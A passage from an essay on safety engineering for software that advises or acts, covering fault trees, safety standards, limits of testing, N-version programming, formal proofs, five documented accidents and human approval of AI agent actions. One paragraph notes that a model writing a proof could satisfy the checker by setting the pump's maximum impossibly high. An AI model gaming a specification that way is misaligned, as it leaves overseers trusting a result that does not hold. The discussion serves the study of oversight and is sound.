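    - the program calculates a wrong rate (1 in 10,000), **or**
    - a nurse enters the wrong weight (1 in 1,000);
  - the limiter fails (1 in 1,000).

For small probabilities, we add to estimate the chance of either event and multiply to estimate the chance of both. The probability of a wrong setting is about 0.0001 + 0.001 = 0.0011. Multiplying by 0.001 for the limiter gives 0.0000011, or about one treatment in 900,000.

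The multiplication is valid only if the limiter fails independently of whatever made the setting wrong. Suppose the designers save money by having the limiter get the safe rate from the program, and that in one software fault out of ten, the safe rate is wrong too. The program alone now causes a lethal rate in 0.0001 × 0.1 of treatments, or 1 in 100,000. Adding the nurse's mistakes brings the total to about 1 in 90,000. The pump is now ten times as dangerous, although the program and the nurse make no more mistakes than before.

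The program's probability of failure is the least trustworthy number in the tree. Engineers can measure how fast a motor wears out by testing other motors of the same kind, but a new program has no such history. For this reason, a tutorial from the NDIA, a US defence industry association, quotes a rule from the military safety standard MIL-STD-882E. The rule requires engineers to consider how much control software has over the hardware, as well as severity and probability.

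### Removing the hazard or guarding against it

The US Department of Defense (2012) issued MIL-STD-882E to set out how its projects should eliminate hazards where possible and reduce the risk from the rest. The standard ranks the remedies, and engineers move down the ranking only when they can't do enough at the step above. For the pump, the steps might be these:

1. Remove the hazard. The hospital uses bags that hold too little of the drug to harm the patient at any speed.
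2. Change the design to reduce the risk. The manufacturer fits a motor that cannot turn as fast.
3. Add a safeguard, such as the limiter. A safeguard of this kind is an *interlock*, a device or check, independent of the main program, that blocks a dangerous action.
4. Add a warning, such as an alarm when the patient's breathing slows.
5. Write procedures and train people. A second nurse checks each setting.

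The lower steps depend on more things going right each time. An alarm works only if someone hears it and knows what to do. A second nurse has to check the thousandth setting as carefully as the first one, even at four in the morning. An earlier edition of the standard, *MIL-STD-882C*, already put procedures and training last.

A safety engineer could place Karnofsky's tool near either end of this ranking, depending on whether the program that calculates the rate is connected to the pump. If it isn't connected, it can't set a lethal rate, however badly it fails, so that hazard has been removed. If it is connected and waits for the nurse to press "confirm", the hazard remains, and the nurse's approval is a procedural safeguard. Both designs meet the condition that nothing happens unless a person decides it, and both may show the nurse the same screen.

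Cutting the connection does not protect the patient from wrong advice. A nurse who trusts the screen can still type the lethal rate into the pump by hand, and only the limiter or the nurse's own judgement can prevent this.

MIL-STD-882E ranks software by how much control it exercises, which is close to ranking it by authority. The top category covers software that controls dangerous hardware when no person or other device could intervene in time. Software that only gives an operator information for a decision ranks much lower, but it ranks near the top if it displays a danger to which the operator must react at once. By that reasoning, a tool whose user has no time to think should get nearly as much scrutiny as an agent.

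### Levels, independent checks and safety cases

Because thorough checking is expensive, the standards require more of it where a failure would do more harm. Makers of airliner software follow DO-178C, which has five levels, from A, where a failure could bring the aircraft down, to E, where it would not affect safety. A developer must meet 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, and people other than the author must do much of the checking.

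IEC 61508, a general standard for industrial equipment, has four *safety integrity levels*. At the highest, a safety function that works continuously must have less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. A level applies to a function such as "stop the pump when the flow is too high". *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) explains that the software that carries out the function inherits its level. If engineers can't separate that software from the rest of the program, the rest gets the same level. This gives developers a reason to keep the critical part small.

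Ladkin and Littlewood also point out that the standard attaches a failure rate to each level but recommends methods of development rather than requiring anyone to demonstrate that the software achieves the rate. They know of very few cases in which developers demonstrated it adequately to an assessor, though they think this should be routine. A certificate at a high level is therefore much stronger evidence of how carefully people made the program than of how often it fails.

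Independent checking brings in someone who did not make the original mistake and has nothing to gain by overlooking it. For the space shuttle, this checking cost $3.2 million a year, out of about $100 million for the software, according to the National Academies. Even so, NASA planned to end it by October 1992, and a committee had to consider whether it should continue.

Developers bring this together in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the pump, the claim might be that, on a staffed ward, it delivers a lethal rate in fewer than one treatment in 500,000. The argument is that two independent things must go wrong first. The evidence would include the tests of the limiter, records of how often nurses mistype a weight, and a drawing showing that the limiter shares no parts or data with the program. An assessor can challenge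 each part separately. If the limiter gets its safe rate from the program, the argument fails however good the test results are, because the two things are no longer independent. If the hospital sends the pump home with a patient, the claim no longer applies, because it covers only staffed wards.

An assessor who only reads the documents can miss a false assumption. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS signals and assured the assessors that there was none at all. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

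### How much failure-free testing proves

The arithmetic that tells a team how many requests a staged release needs also limits what a clean record can prove. If a program's failures come at random at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is *e^(−λT)*. This falls to 5% when *λT* = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. After *T* hours without a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below

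*λ = 3/T*.

Ladkin and Littlewood give the corresponding figure for 99% confidence as 4.6/*T*.

To show by testing that a program fails no more than once in 1,000 hours, engineers need 3,000 hours without a failure, or about four months on one machine. Designers of aircraft controls often aim for one failure in a billion hours, which would take 3 billion hours of testing, or about 342,000 years on one machine. With 10,000 machines, the test would still take 34 years. With a million, it would take about four months, but software normally runs on that many machines only after its release, so the users would be the test subjects. Any change to the program restarts the count, unless the engineers can show that the change did not matter.

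In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli used an even stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A single machine that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure.

They also considered whether repeated correction, the process in Karnofsky's cycle, could reach the target faster. They used data from an experiment in which programmers removed faults one at a time. After the first repair the program still failed on 98% of inputs, and after the sixth on under 0.08%. At that pace, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs. But each remaining fault is rarer than the last and takes longer to appear, so finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Karnofsky's cycle removes common faults quickly but would take too long to find the rare ones,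 so it is acceptable only if a rare failure does limited damage.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in another 1993 paper. They thought that engineers could establish somewhat more by combining tests with other evidence, such as good development practice, but nowhere near enough for the most demanding targets. An airliner's program may fail less than once in a billion hours, but nobody can know this from testing before the airliner flies.

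Even the modest versions of the calculation have strict conditions. Somebody must detect every failure, and future inputs must follow the same distribution as past ones. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distributions be identical, not just similar. In their example, a certain combination of inputs puts a program into a maintenance mode, where it stops doing its normal job. That combination never occurred in the old use but occasionally occurs in the new one, so the program fails there despite its long record without failures.

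### Twenty-seven versions of one program

If one program can't be shown to be reliable enough, several together might be. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write *N* programs from the same specification, and the system takes a vote on their results. Butler and Finelli show why this looks attractive. If three versions run once a second, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each run, each would fail about every twelve days. If they fail independently, the probability that two fail together is about 3 × (1/1,000,000)² per run, or once in over 10,000 years.

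Like the fault tree, the calculation assumes independence, which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Earlier use had removed many ambiguities from the specification. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more random cases and compared their answers with those of a 28th program that had already passed several million tests.

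Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. Butler and Finelli give the average failure rate as 0.0007. If the programs had failed independently at that rate, the chance of eight failing together on any one input would have been less than one in a billion billion, yet eight did fail together on some inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99% confidence level.

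The researchers had expected something like this, because people tend to have trouble with the same difficult parts of a problem even when they work alone. When asked which parts had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

The programmers were students, most with only a few months of work experience, and they wrote one fairly small program. Researchers disagreed about how widely the result applies, though Butler and Finelli report that other experiments confirmed it. They also say that no experiment can justify the assumption for extremely reliable programs. A team could test for 100 years without seeing a joint failure and still underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of several hundred.

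Separate versions can still be worth having. The shuttle's backup program took over in the simulator when four identical copies of the main program had frozen. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and if their outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected and left the crew to land by other procedures. But engineers can't multiply the versions' failure rates together and put the result in a safety case. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions cheap and that people are experimenting with them again. Cost was a large part of the old objection. The other part was shared mistakes, and programs written by one model may share them at least as often as programs written by students who used the same textbooks.

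### What a proof proves

Formal verification avoids the limits of testing by covering every input at once. For example, a line in the pump's program might mean "if the rate is above the maximum, set it to the maximum". After that line, the rate is never above the maximum, because a rate that was too high now equals the maximum and any other rate is unchanged. This reasoning covers every possible rate without testing any of them. But it does not prove that the maximum is right for this patient, or that the motor turns at the speed the program specifies.

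To prove a whole program correct, people write its specification in formal logic, describe in the same logic what each instruction does, and prove that every possible run stays within the specification. Software called a proof checker then verifies each step. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, or very small operating-system core, that keeps other programs apart. Its developers finished the first proof in 2009, after roughly 20 person-years of work. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of code, and the space shuttle's program was nearly fifty times as long.

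The proof gives stronger assurance than any test. According to seL4, it rules out whole classes of common mistakes, including buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. CrowdStrike's crash came from a similar mistake, a read past the end of a list. A proof also makes the isolation that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended more reliable, because it covers the code that enforces that isolation.

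The proofs of seL4 still rest on assumptions, which *What the Proofs Assume* sets out in unusual detail. The developers assume that the hardware works as they have modelled it, and that about 340 lines of low-level code on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines that start the system are correct. They also assume that no devices write directly to memory, or that those that do are well behaved. The proof that secrets do not leak does not cover timing leaks, in which an attacker learns something from how long an operation takes. The developers also warn that not every property is available on every platform and configuration, so a buyer needs to check which proof covers their machine.

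A proof is valuable in large part because a short list of assumptions is much easier to inspect than thousands of lines of code. Those assumptions are also where verified systems go wrong. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems, programs that run across several computers, whose developers had verified them. They found 16 bugs caused by the verified code's false assumptions about other parts, such as the network or the file system. A similar problem has occurred in cryptography. Researchers had proved that the standard Wi-Fi method for agreeing on a key kept the key secret, but in 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke the protection by making devices install the same key twice. The proof was correct but did not cover when a device installs a key.

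Proofs have started to take less human effort because language models can write them. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave models thousands of formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language built for verification, but on only 27% in Lean, which mathematicians also use. On a related Dafny task, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% within a year. The programs in these tasks are far smaller than an operating system, and the figures are a year old.

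An AI-written proof doesn't require anyone to trust the AI, because the checker rejects any wrong step. But the checker doesn't test whether the specification is right, so a model asked to prove that the pump never exceeds its maximum can succeed by setting the maximum higher than any pump could reach. A person who knows what the drug does still has to read the specification.

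## What do accidents teach about software that advises and software that acts?

Karnofsky expected a tool to be safer than an agent because a person decides whether to act on its answer. Five well-documented accidents test that expectation. In four of them, software controlled the machinery. In the fifth, a mid-air collision that killed 71 people near Lake Constance in 2002, the software could only give the pilots instructions.

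### Therac-25, 1985 to 1987

The Therac-25 treated cancer with a beam of electrons or, for deeper tumours, X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents. Leveson and Turner (1993) pieced together the standard account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

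The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had helped build two earlier models, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, whose hardware could work without a computer. The Therac-20 had its own protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. On the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of this protection and left out some of the hardware. One programmer wrote the code over several years, starting from the Therac-6 program, and AECL also reused routines from the Therac-20. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL excluded programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion and did not explain the figure.

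On 21 March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an operator entered a prescription at a terminal outside the treatment room. She typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, moved the cursor up and corrected it. The screen showed that the settings were verified and the beam was ready, so she pressed "B" to turn it on. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". A sheet on the machine's side explained this only as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that it meant the dose was either too high or too low. The display showed 6 units delivered out of 202. The machine often paused, which had only been a nuisance in the past, so she pressed "P" to proceed.

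The patient in the treatment room had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the second burst hit him. The operator couldn't see or hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He died five months later. His prescribed dose was 180 rads, but simulations suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 in less than a second.

AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, failed to reproduce the fault, and reportedly said that an overdose was impossible. The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks. This time she and the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, kept trying until they could reproduce Malfunction 54. Leveson and Turner report that they had to type quickly to trigger it.

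The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets. If the operator changed the mode during that time, after the program had registered her entries as complete, one part of the program kept the beam settings for X-rays while another moved the turntable to the position for electrons. X-ray treatment needs a far stronger beam because the equipment on the turntable absorbs most of it. With the turntable in the electron position, this stronger beam went straight into the patient. The program appears not to have checked that the two settings matched.

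The operator had authorised both bursts by pressing a key, but the treatment she approved existed only on her screen.

The Therac-20 had the same error. At a radiation therapy school in Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that fuses blew as often as three times a week when a new class of students started using the machine, and then not for months. After hearing about the Tyler accidents, he traced this to the odd ways students edited the settings. The Therac-20's circuits kept the beam from turning on, so nobody was hurt. Accidents seldom allow such a clear comparison of the same programming error with and without independent hardware protection.

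Leveson and Turner consider the unhelpful screen "a side issue", and they must be right about the first burst at Tyler, which did its harm before any message appeared. They also argue against treating a particular bug as the cause, because complex software will always have another bug. The first correction also did some harm. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL modified the machines and claimed they were now at least five orders of magnitude safer. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, later developed strange burns, the staff believed the machine couldn't be responsible, partly because of this claim.

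AECL eventually gave the Therac-25 a circuit that stops the beam after one pulse if the radiation is too strong. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* reports that people who inspected the software for two critical functions found no wrong path through it but couldn't be confident in code that complex, so those functions got interlocks that didn't depend on the computer. The industry didn't settle on this solution. In 2017, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that manufacturers still use.

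### Ariane 5 flight 501, 4 June 1996

The first flight of Ariane 5, a new European rocket, lasted about 40 seconds. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures where the rocket is pointing and how it is moving. It sent these measurements to the main computer, which steered by swivelling the engine nozzles. A second, identical unit was on standby in case the first one broke.

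The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. One part aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4, this part kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that a countdown stopped at the last moment could restart quickly, a feature the launch team had used once, in 1989. Like the old Power Peg code at Knight Capital, it no longer had a purpose on Ariane 5. Ariane 5's developers kept it for commonality, and the board presumed they were reluctant to change software that worked.

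Ariane 5 builds up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, a number related to that speed exceeded 32,767, the largest value that fits in the 16-bit format the program was converting it to. The developers had known that seven variables could cause such an error. They protected four but left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the processor. They reasoned, correctly for Ariane 4, that those three values either couldn't grow so large or had a wide margin.

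The specification required the unit to shut down its processor after any such error. That makes sense if errors come from broken hardware, because the other unit can take over. But the standby unit ran the same software and had failed in the same way a twentieth of a second earlier. The active unit then transmitted diagnostic data, which the main computer used as flight data. The computer swivelled the nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that hadn't happened, and the rocket broke up within about two seconds, too quickly for anyone on the ground to intervene.

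The engineers never tested Ariane 5's inertial reference unit on the rocket's trajectory, because the project's partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's specification. The full flight simulations used a software model in place of the unit, partly because the engineers considered the real one already qualified. After the accident, investigators reproduced the failure by running the unit's software with the actual trajectory.

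The board blamed errors in specification and design. It also criticised the assumption that software is correct until shown to be at fault, and recommended assuming that it is faulty until shown to be correct. The inertial unit only reported numbers and had no authority over the engines. The program on the main computer acted on those numbers without checking that they made sense. It played much the same role as the master program that Tallinn described to Karnofsky.

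### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

Late that evening two aircraft were flying towards the same point at the same height, about 36,000 feet, near the German town of Überlingen. One was a Tupolev airliner from Moscow with 69 people on board, and the other was a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots. Both had TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and, if a collision threatens, tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. TCAS doesn't move the controls. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructs the events to the nearest second, in universal time.

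- **21:34:42** TCAS warns both crews of traffic.
- **21:34:49** The controller in Zurich sees the danger and tells the Tupolev to descend quickly.
- **21:34:56** As the Tupolev's pilot pushes the nose down, TCAS tells that crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's captain obeys.
- **21:34:59** A Tupolev copilot with no assigned duties that night points out that TCAS says "climb". The captain answers that the controller is guiding them down.
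- **21:35:03** The controller repeats his instruction. He then gives the position of the other aircraft as to the right, when it is to the left.
- **21:35:19** The Boeing's crew report their descent by radio, but the controller doesn't take it in, because another aircraft is calling him on a second frequency.
- **21:35:24** TCAS tells the Tupolev's crew to climb faster, and the copilot speaks up again.
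- **21:35:32** The aircraft collide.

The controller was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice management had tolerated for years. Technicians had put the radar into a reduced mode for maintenance. He didn't know that this had removed a visual alert that would have warned him two and a half minutes before the collision. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the conflict two minutes before the collision but couldn't get through because the telephones were out of order.

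The BFU found no defect in either aircraft and no evidence that TCAS had malfunctioned. It concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS hadn't reacted. It also assumed that the Tupolev's crew would have followed TCAS if the controller hadn't spoken first. So either safeguard would probably have worked without the other.

The pilots had no clear rule for choosing between TCAS and the controller. The Tupolev's operations manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS command, but also described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding collisions. The international rules left pilots to use their best judgement. BFU named two immediate causes, the controller's late instruction and the crew's descent against TCAS. It also blamed the contradictory rules and the staffing in Zurich. It recommended that pilots follow TCAS whatever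 a controller says, unless that would endanger the aircraft.

### Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose pointed steeply up. According to AirlineRatings, the flight control software MCAS was meant to make the MAX handle like its predecessors. When a sensor showed that the plane was at too steep an angle to the oncoming air, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

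Boeing made MCAS more powerful during the design, according to the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's 2020 report on the aircraft. At first MCAS could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees at a time, and only when the aircraft was also pulling a high g-force. After test flights revealed a handling problem at low speed, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the g-force condition, so a single angle sensor could trigger the system. If the pilots trimmed the nose back up and the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS could push the nose down again five seconds later.

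On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX took off from Jakarta with a faulty sensor. A stall warning shook the captain's control column. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. The captain countered it more than twenty times, then handed over to the first officer, who did not keep the nose up. *lion air flight 610*, an online account of the official report, says the first officer was pulling with 103 pounds of force near the end. All 189 people on board died.

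Boeing hadn't told the airlines' pilots that MCAS existed. *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by Indonesia's accident investigators, KNKT, found that the aircraft had shown similar problems on its previous flight. People were an effective safeguard against the same fault on that flight, when the crew switched off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser and landed safely. But the crew left an incomplete record of the trouble, and mechanics didn't fix it.

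After the crash, Boeing and the US regulator reminded pilots of this procedure. On 10 March 2019, an angle sensor also failed on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX leaving Addis Ababa. The pilots did switch off the motor, but by then they were flying too fast to turn the stabiliser by hand. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft hit the ground, killing all 157 people on board (SKYbrary, *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*).

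Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted push and respond within about four seconds. The House committee reported that in 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. American investigators reported in 2019 that Boeing's tests of pilot reactions had left out the other alarms that a bad sensor sets off.

Investigators divided the blame differently. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that KNKT listed nine contributing factors. In the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), a former head of accident investigation at the US regulator said the findings confirmed both an unsafe design and poor oversight. Ethiopia's final report in 2022 attributed the second crash to MCAS. French and American investigators agreed about MCAS but objected that the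 report included too little about how the crew had managed the engines and the trim. The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors and pushes the nose down only once per event, and the pilots can overcome it by pulling back.

### Uber's test car in Tempe, 18 March 2018

A Volvo running Uber's driving software was travelling at about 45 miles an hour at night in Tempe, Arizona, when Elaine Herzberg pushed a bicycle across the road in front of it. The car's only occupant was an operator whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in 2019.

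The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, switching back and forth. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it couldn't predict that she was walking into the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because the designers hadn't provided for people who cross the road outside a crosswalk.

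The software calculated that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, because false alarms made the car brake violently, and Uber relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies. But the software didn't alert the operator until 0.2 seconds before impact, and she had been looking down at her phone for most of the last six seconds. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour and killed her.

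Braking at the software's permitted maximum from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the speed to under 20, by a rough calculation that ignores brake lag. Volvo's own emergency braking might have done better, but Uber had disabled it while its software was driving, to stop the two systems interfering with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, and its system avoided her in 17 of them.

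The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators weakly, and doing too little about the complacency that sets in when people monitor automation. Some months before the crash, the company had cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

### Comparing the accidents

| | Authority of the software | Independent safeguard | Human role | Assumption that failed |
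|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | set up and fired the beam after a keypress | AECL had left out some of the hardware interlocks | start each treatment, judge error messages | testing and use had removed the dangerous errors |
| Ariane 501 | steered the rocket | a standby unit with identical software | none in flight | code that worked on Ariane 4 would work on Ariane 5 |
| Überlingen | none, TCAS gave spoken and visual commands | the controller, whose advice conflicted | fly the manoeuvre | both crews would obey TCAS |
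| 737 MAX | moved the stabiliser, repeatedly | none on the sensor, a switch for the motor | recognise the fault and switch the motor off | pilots would react within about four seconds |
| Uber, Tempe | steered, accelerated and braked | Uber had disabled Volvo's emergency braking | watch the road and take over | the operator would be watching |

The five accidents suggest that a person needs both enough time and accurate information to act as a safeguard. The Therac-25's first burst was over in less than a second, and Uber's operator had a fifth of a second after the alarm. The Lion Air crew had several minutes but knew nothing about the system they were fighting. The Therac-25's operator had all the time she wanted before pressing "P", but only a false reading to go on. Five accidents, picked because investigators documented them well, can't show whether software that acts kills more people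 than software that advises. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily, test what people tend to do when they have enough time and accurate information.

Past use had also misled people. AECL and the Ariane engineers relied on their older code, and Boeing relied on a judgement about pilots that it had first made for a much weaker version of MCAS. In each case the conditions had since changed. Ladkin and Littlewood warn of this danger when engineers rely on a clean record.

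### Leveson's model of accidents

Nancy Leveson later developed observations like these into a general theory in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) and the book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She argues that safety is a problem of control. Designers, managers, regulators, operators and programs all act as controllers that are supposed to keep a system within safe limits, and an accident happens when they control the interactions between its parts inadequately. Engineers had traditionally seen an accident as a chain of failures, each causing the next, and tried to make each part more reliable. In her model, an accident can happen even when every part meets its specification.

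In this model every controller needs a picture of the system it controls, which Leveson calls a process model, and feedback to keep it accurate. At Überlingen the controller believed the Boeing was flying level, and the Tupolev's captain believed the controller could see the whole situation. Both acted sensibly given what they believed. A message from TCAS to the ground could have corrected the controller's belief, and the BFU recommended adding one. On Ariane 501 the main computer's process model was wrong because it read diagnostic data as flight data.

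The claim about working components fits some cases better than others. Ariane 501 is the clearest, since the unit shut itself down as its specification required. No equipment failed in the two aircraft at Überlingen, though people made mistakes. Uber's software braked late by design. The MAX crashes, however, began with broken sensors, and the Therac-25 had a plain programming error. Even there, the model explains why the Therac-20 blew fuses while the Therac-25 killed people, which the error alone can't explain.

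The theory is so broad that it is hard to see what could count against it. After any accident, an investigator can name some control that would have prevented it. The theory's value depends on whether engineers can find the missing controls beforehand, and analysing five accidents in hindsight provides little evidence about whether they can.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that a system with two properties will sooner or later have a serious accident, however good its operators. The first is *interactive complexity*, which means that the system's parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. The second is *tight coupling*, which means that one event follows another so fast that there is no time to stop and think. Perrow called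 such accidents normal because they follow from the properties of the system itself. Extra safety devices may not help, since each adds new interactions. He concluded that society should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

At Überlingen, TCAS, a device that engineers had added to prevent collisions, turned an instruction that would have worked into one that didn't, and the crews had 36 seconds between its first command and the impact. The accident seems to support Perrow, but the remedy was a rule about which instruction to follow, and it made the system simpler. Leveson's reply to Perrow is similar: designers choose how complex and tightly coupled a system is, and they can choose differently. AECL could have kept the interlocks, and the Ariane engineers could have switched off a function that the rocket didn't need.

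Berkeley researchers including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts started from the opposite observation, that some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems for years with very few serious accidents. They spent time on aircraft carriers, in air traffic control centres and at a nuclear plant. On a carrier's deck, they found that crews trained constantly, several people watched the same operation, and even the lowest-ranking sailor could halt a landing. Such *high-reliability organisations* reward people for reporting their own mistakes and let whoever knows most about a problem make the decisions.

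The organisations behind these accidents did the reverse. AECL told the hospital in Tyler that it knew of no other overdoses, though one had happened in Hamilton months earlier. The Zurich centre let one controller do the work of two. On the Tupolev, the crew member who twice mentioned the command to climb was the one with no assigned duty. These failings make the Berkeley findings plausible but don't prove them, because nobody has counted the organisations that behaved just as badly and had no accident.

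The political scientist Scott Sagan tried a harder test in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He examined the US military's control of nuclear weapons, which looked like a success for the optimists because there had never been an accidental detonation. The archives contained a long series of close calls, some caused by the safety measures themselves, and Sagan mostly agreed with Perrow. Leveson and colleagues objected in 2009 that both schools treat reliability and safety as the same thing. The remaining disagreement is over whether anyone can anticipate the interactions that matter in the most complex systems. Perrow thought nobody could, while Leveson thinks engineers can anticipate enough of them if they look for unsafe control as well as broken parts.

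### How an adviser takes part in an accident

TCAS does well on most of the five tool conditions. It calculates and announces the result, and nothing happens unless a pilot moves the controls. Its report falls short, because the crew hears "climb, climb" without any reasons, alternatives, or mention of what the other aircraft has been told. A fuller report would hardly help, because a pilot should start the manoeuvre within five seconds. Such a short deadline would put TCAS near the top of MIL-STD-882E's ranking of software.

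The danger also came from advising more than one pilot, because TCAS chooses a pair of manoeuvres that are safe only together. The Boeing's crew did everything right, but their descent was fatal because the other crew didn't carry out its manoeuvre. A person who reviews one half of such a plan can't tell whether it is good without knowing whether someone else will carry out the other half. Karnofsky's examples, such as a driver choosing a route, involve a single user, so they don't raise this problem.

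The BFU's solution was to require pilots to always obey TCAS. It accepted that the final decision should in principle be theirs, but noted that they have no better basis for it than TCAS can give. Software that people must always obey within seconds has almost as much power as software with the authority to act, even though it executes nothing itself. On some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot now flies the TCAS manoeuvre itself unless the pilot disconnects it.

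## Does a person who approves each proposal remain in control?

Under the fourth tool condition, nothing happens unless a person decides it. Software can partly enforce this by pausing until someone presses "approve", but people can press the button without deciding anything. The crews near Überlingen and the operator in Tempe had only seconds to act, but an approver at a desk usually has longer.

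Suppose an AI agent asks an engineer for permission to delete a folder of old customer records. To make a real decision, she needs time to look in the folder and an understanding of what the command does and whether a backup exists. She also needs an alternative, such as archiving the records. Without one, she will agree to anything that frees space if the disk is full and the service will stop within a minute. Her employer must let her refuse even when that delays the work. After a thousand harmless deletions, hardly anyone checks the next folder, so she also has to meet bad requests often enough to keep expecting them.

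An experiment supports this last requirement. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in *Nature* that volunteers searching cluttered images for a particular kind of object missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

### The ironies of automation

Industrial plants had this problem long before AI agents. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described control-room operators whose job had changed from running a process to watching a computer run it. She observed that designers automate because they consider operators unreliable, then leave the operators the tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate. Those tasks usually include noticing that the automation has failed and taking over from it.

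People lose skills they don't use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching an automated plant may no longer be good at running it by hand. He takes over when something has already gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. He also lacks a current picture of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran a process by hand would sometimes come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it.

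Even a highly motivated person can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Managers sometimes made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a person can press an approval button without taking in what the proposal says.

She also saw a problem that closer attention would not solve. A company installs the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. If the computer works too fast or considers too many factors for a person to follow, the operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Checking also takes effort. She cited a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse because the operators still made the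 decisions themselves and had to check the computer too.

Bainbridge's remedies included letting operators run the plant by hand for part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. Where people must check a computer's decisions in detail, she wanted the computer to use methods and a pace they could follow, even if other methods worked better. Karnofsky's tool has to explain itself to its user, so it too may have to plan less well than it could. Her final irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most spending on training.

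### What people do with wrong advice

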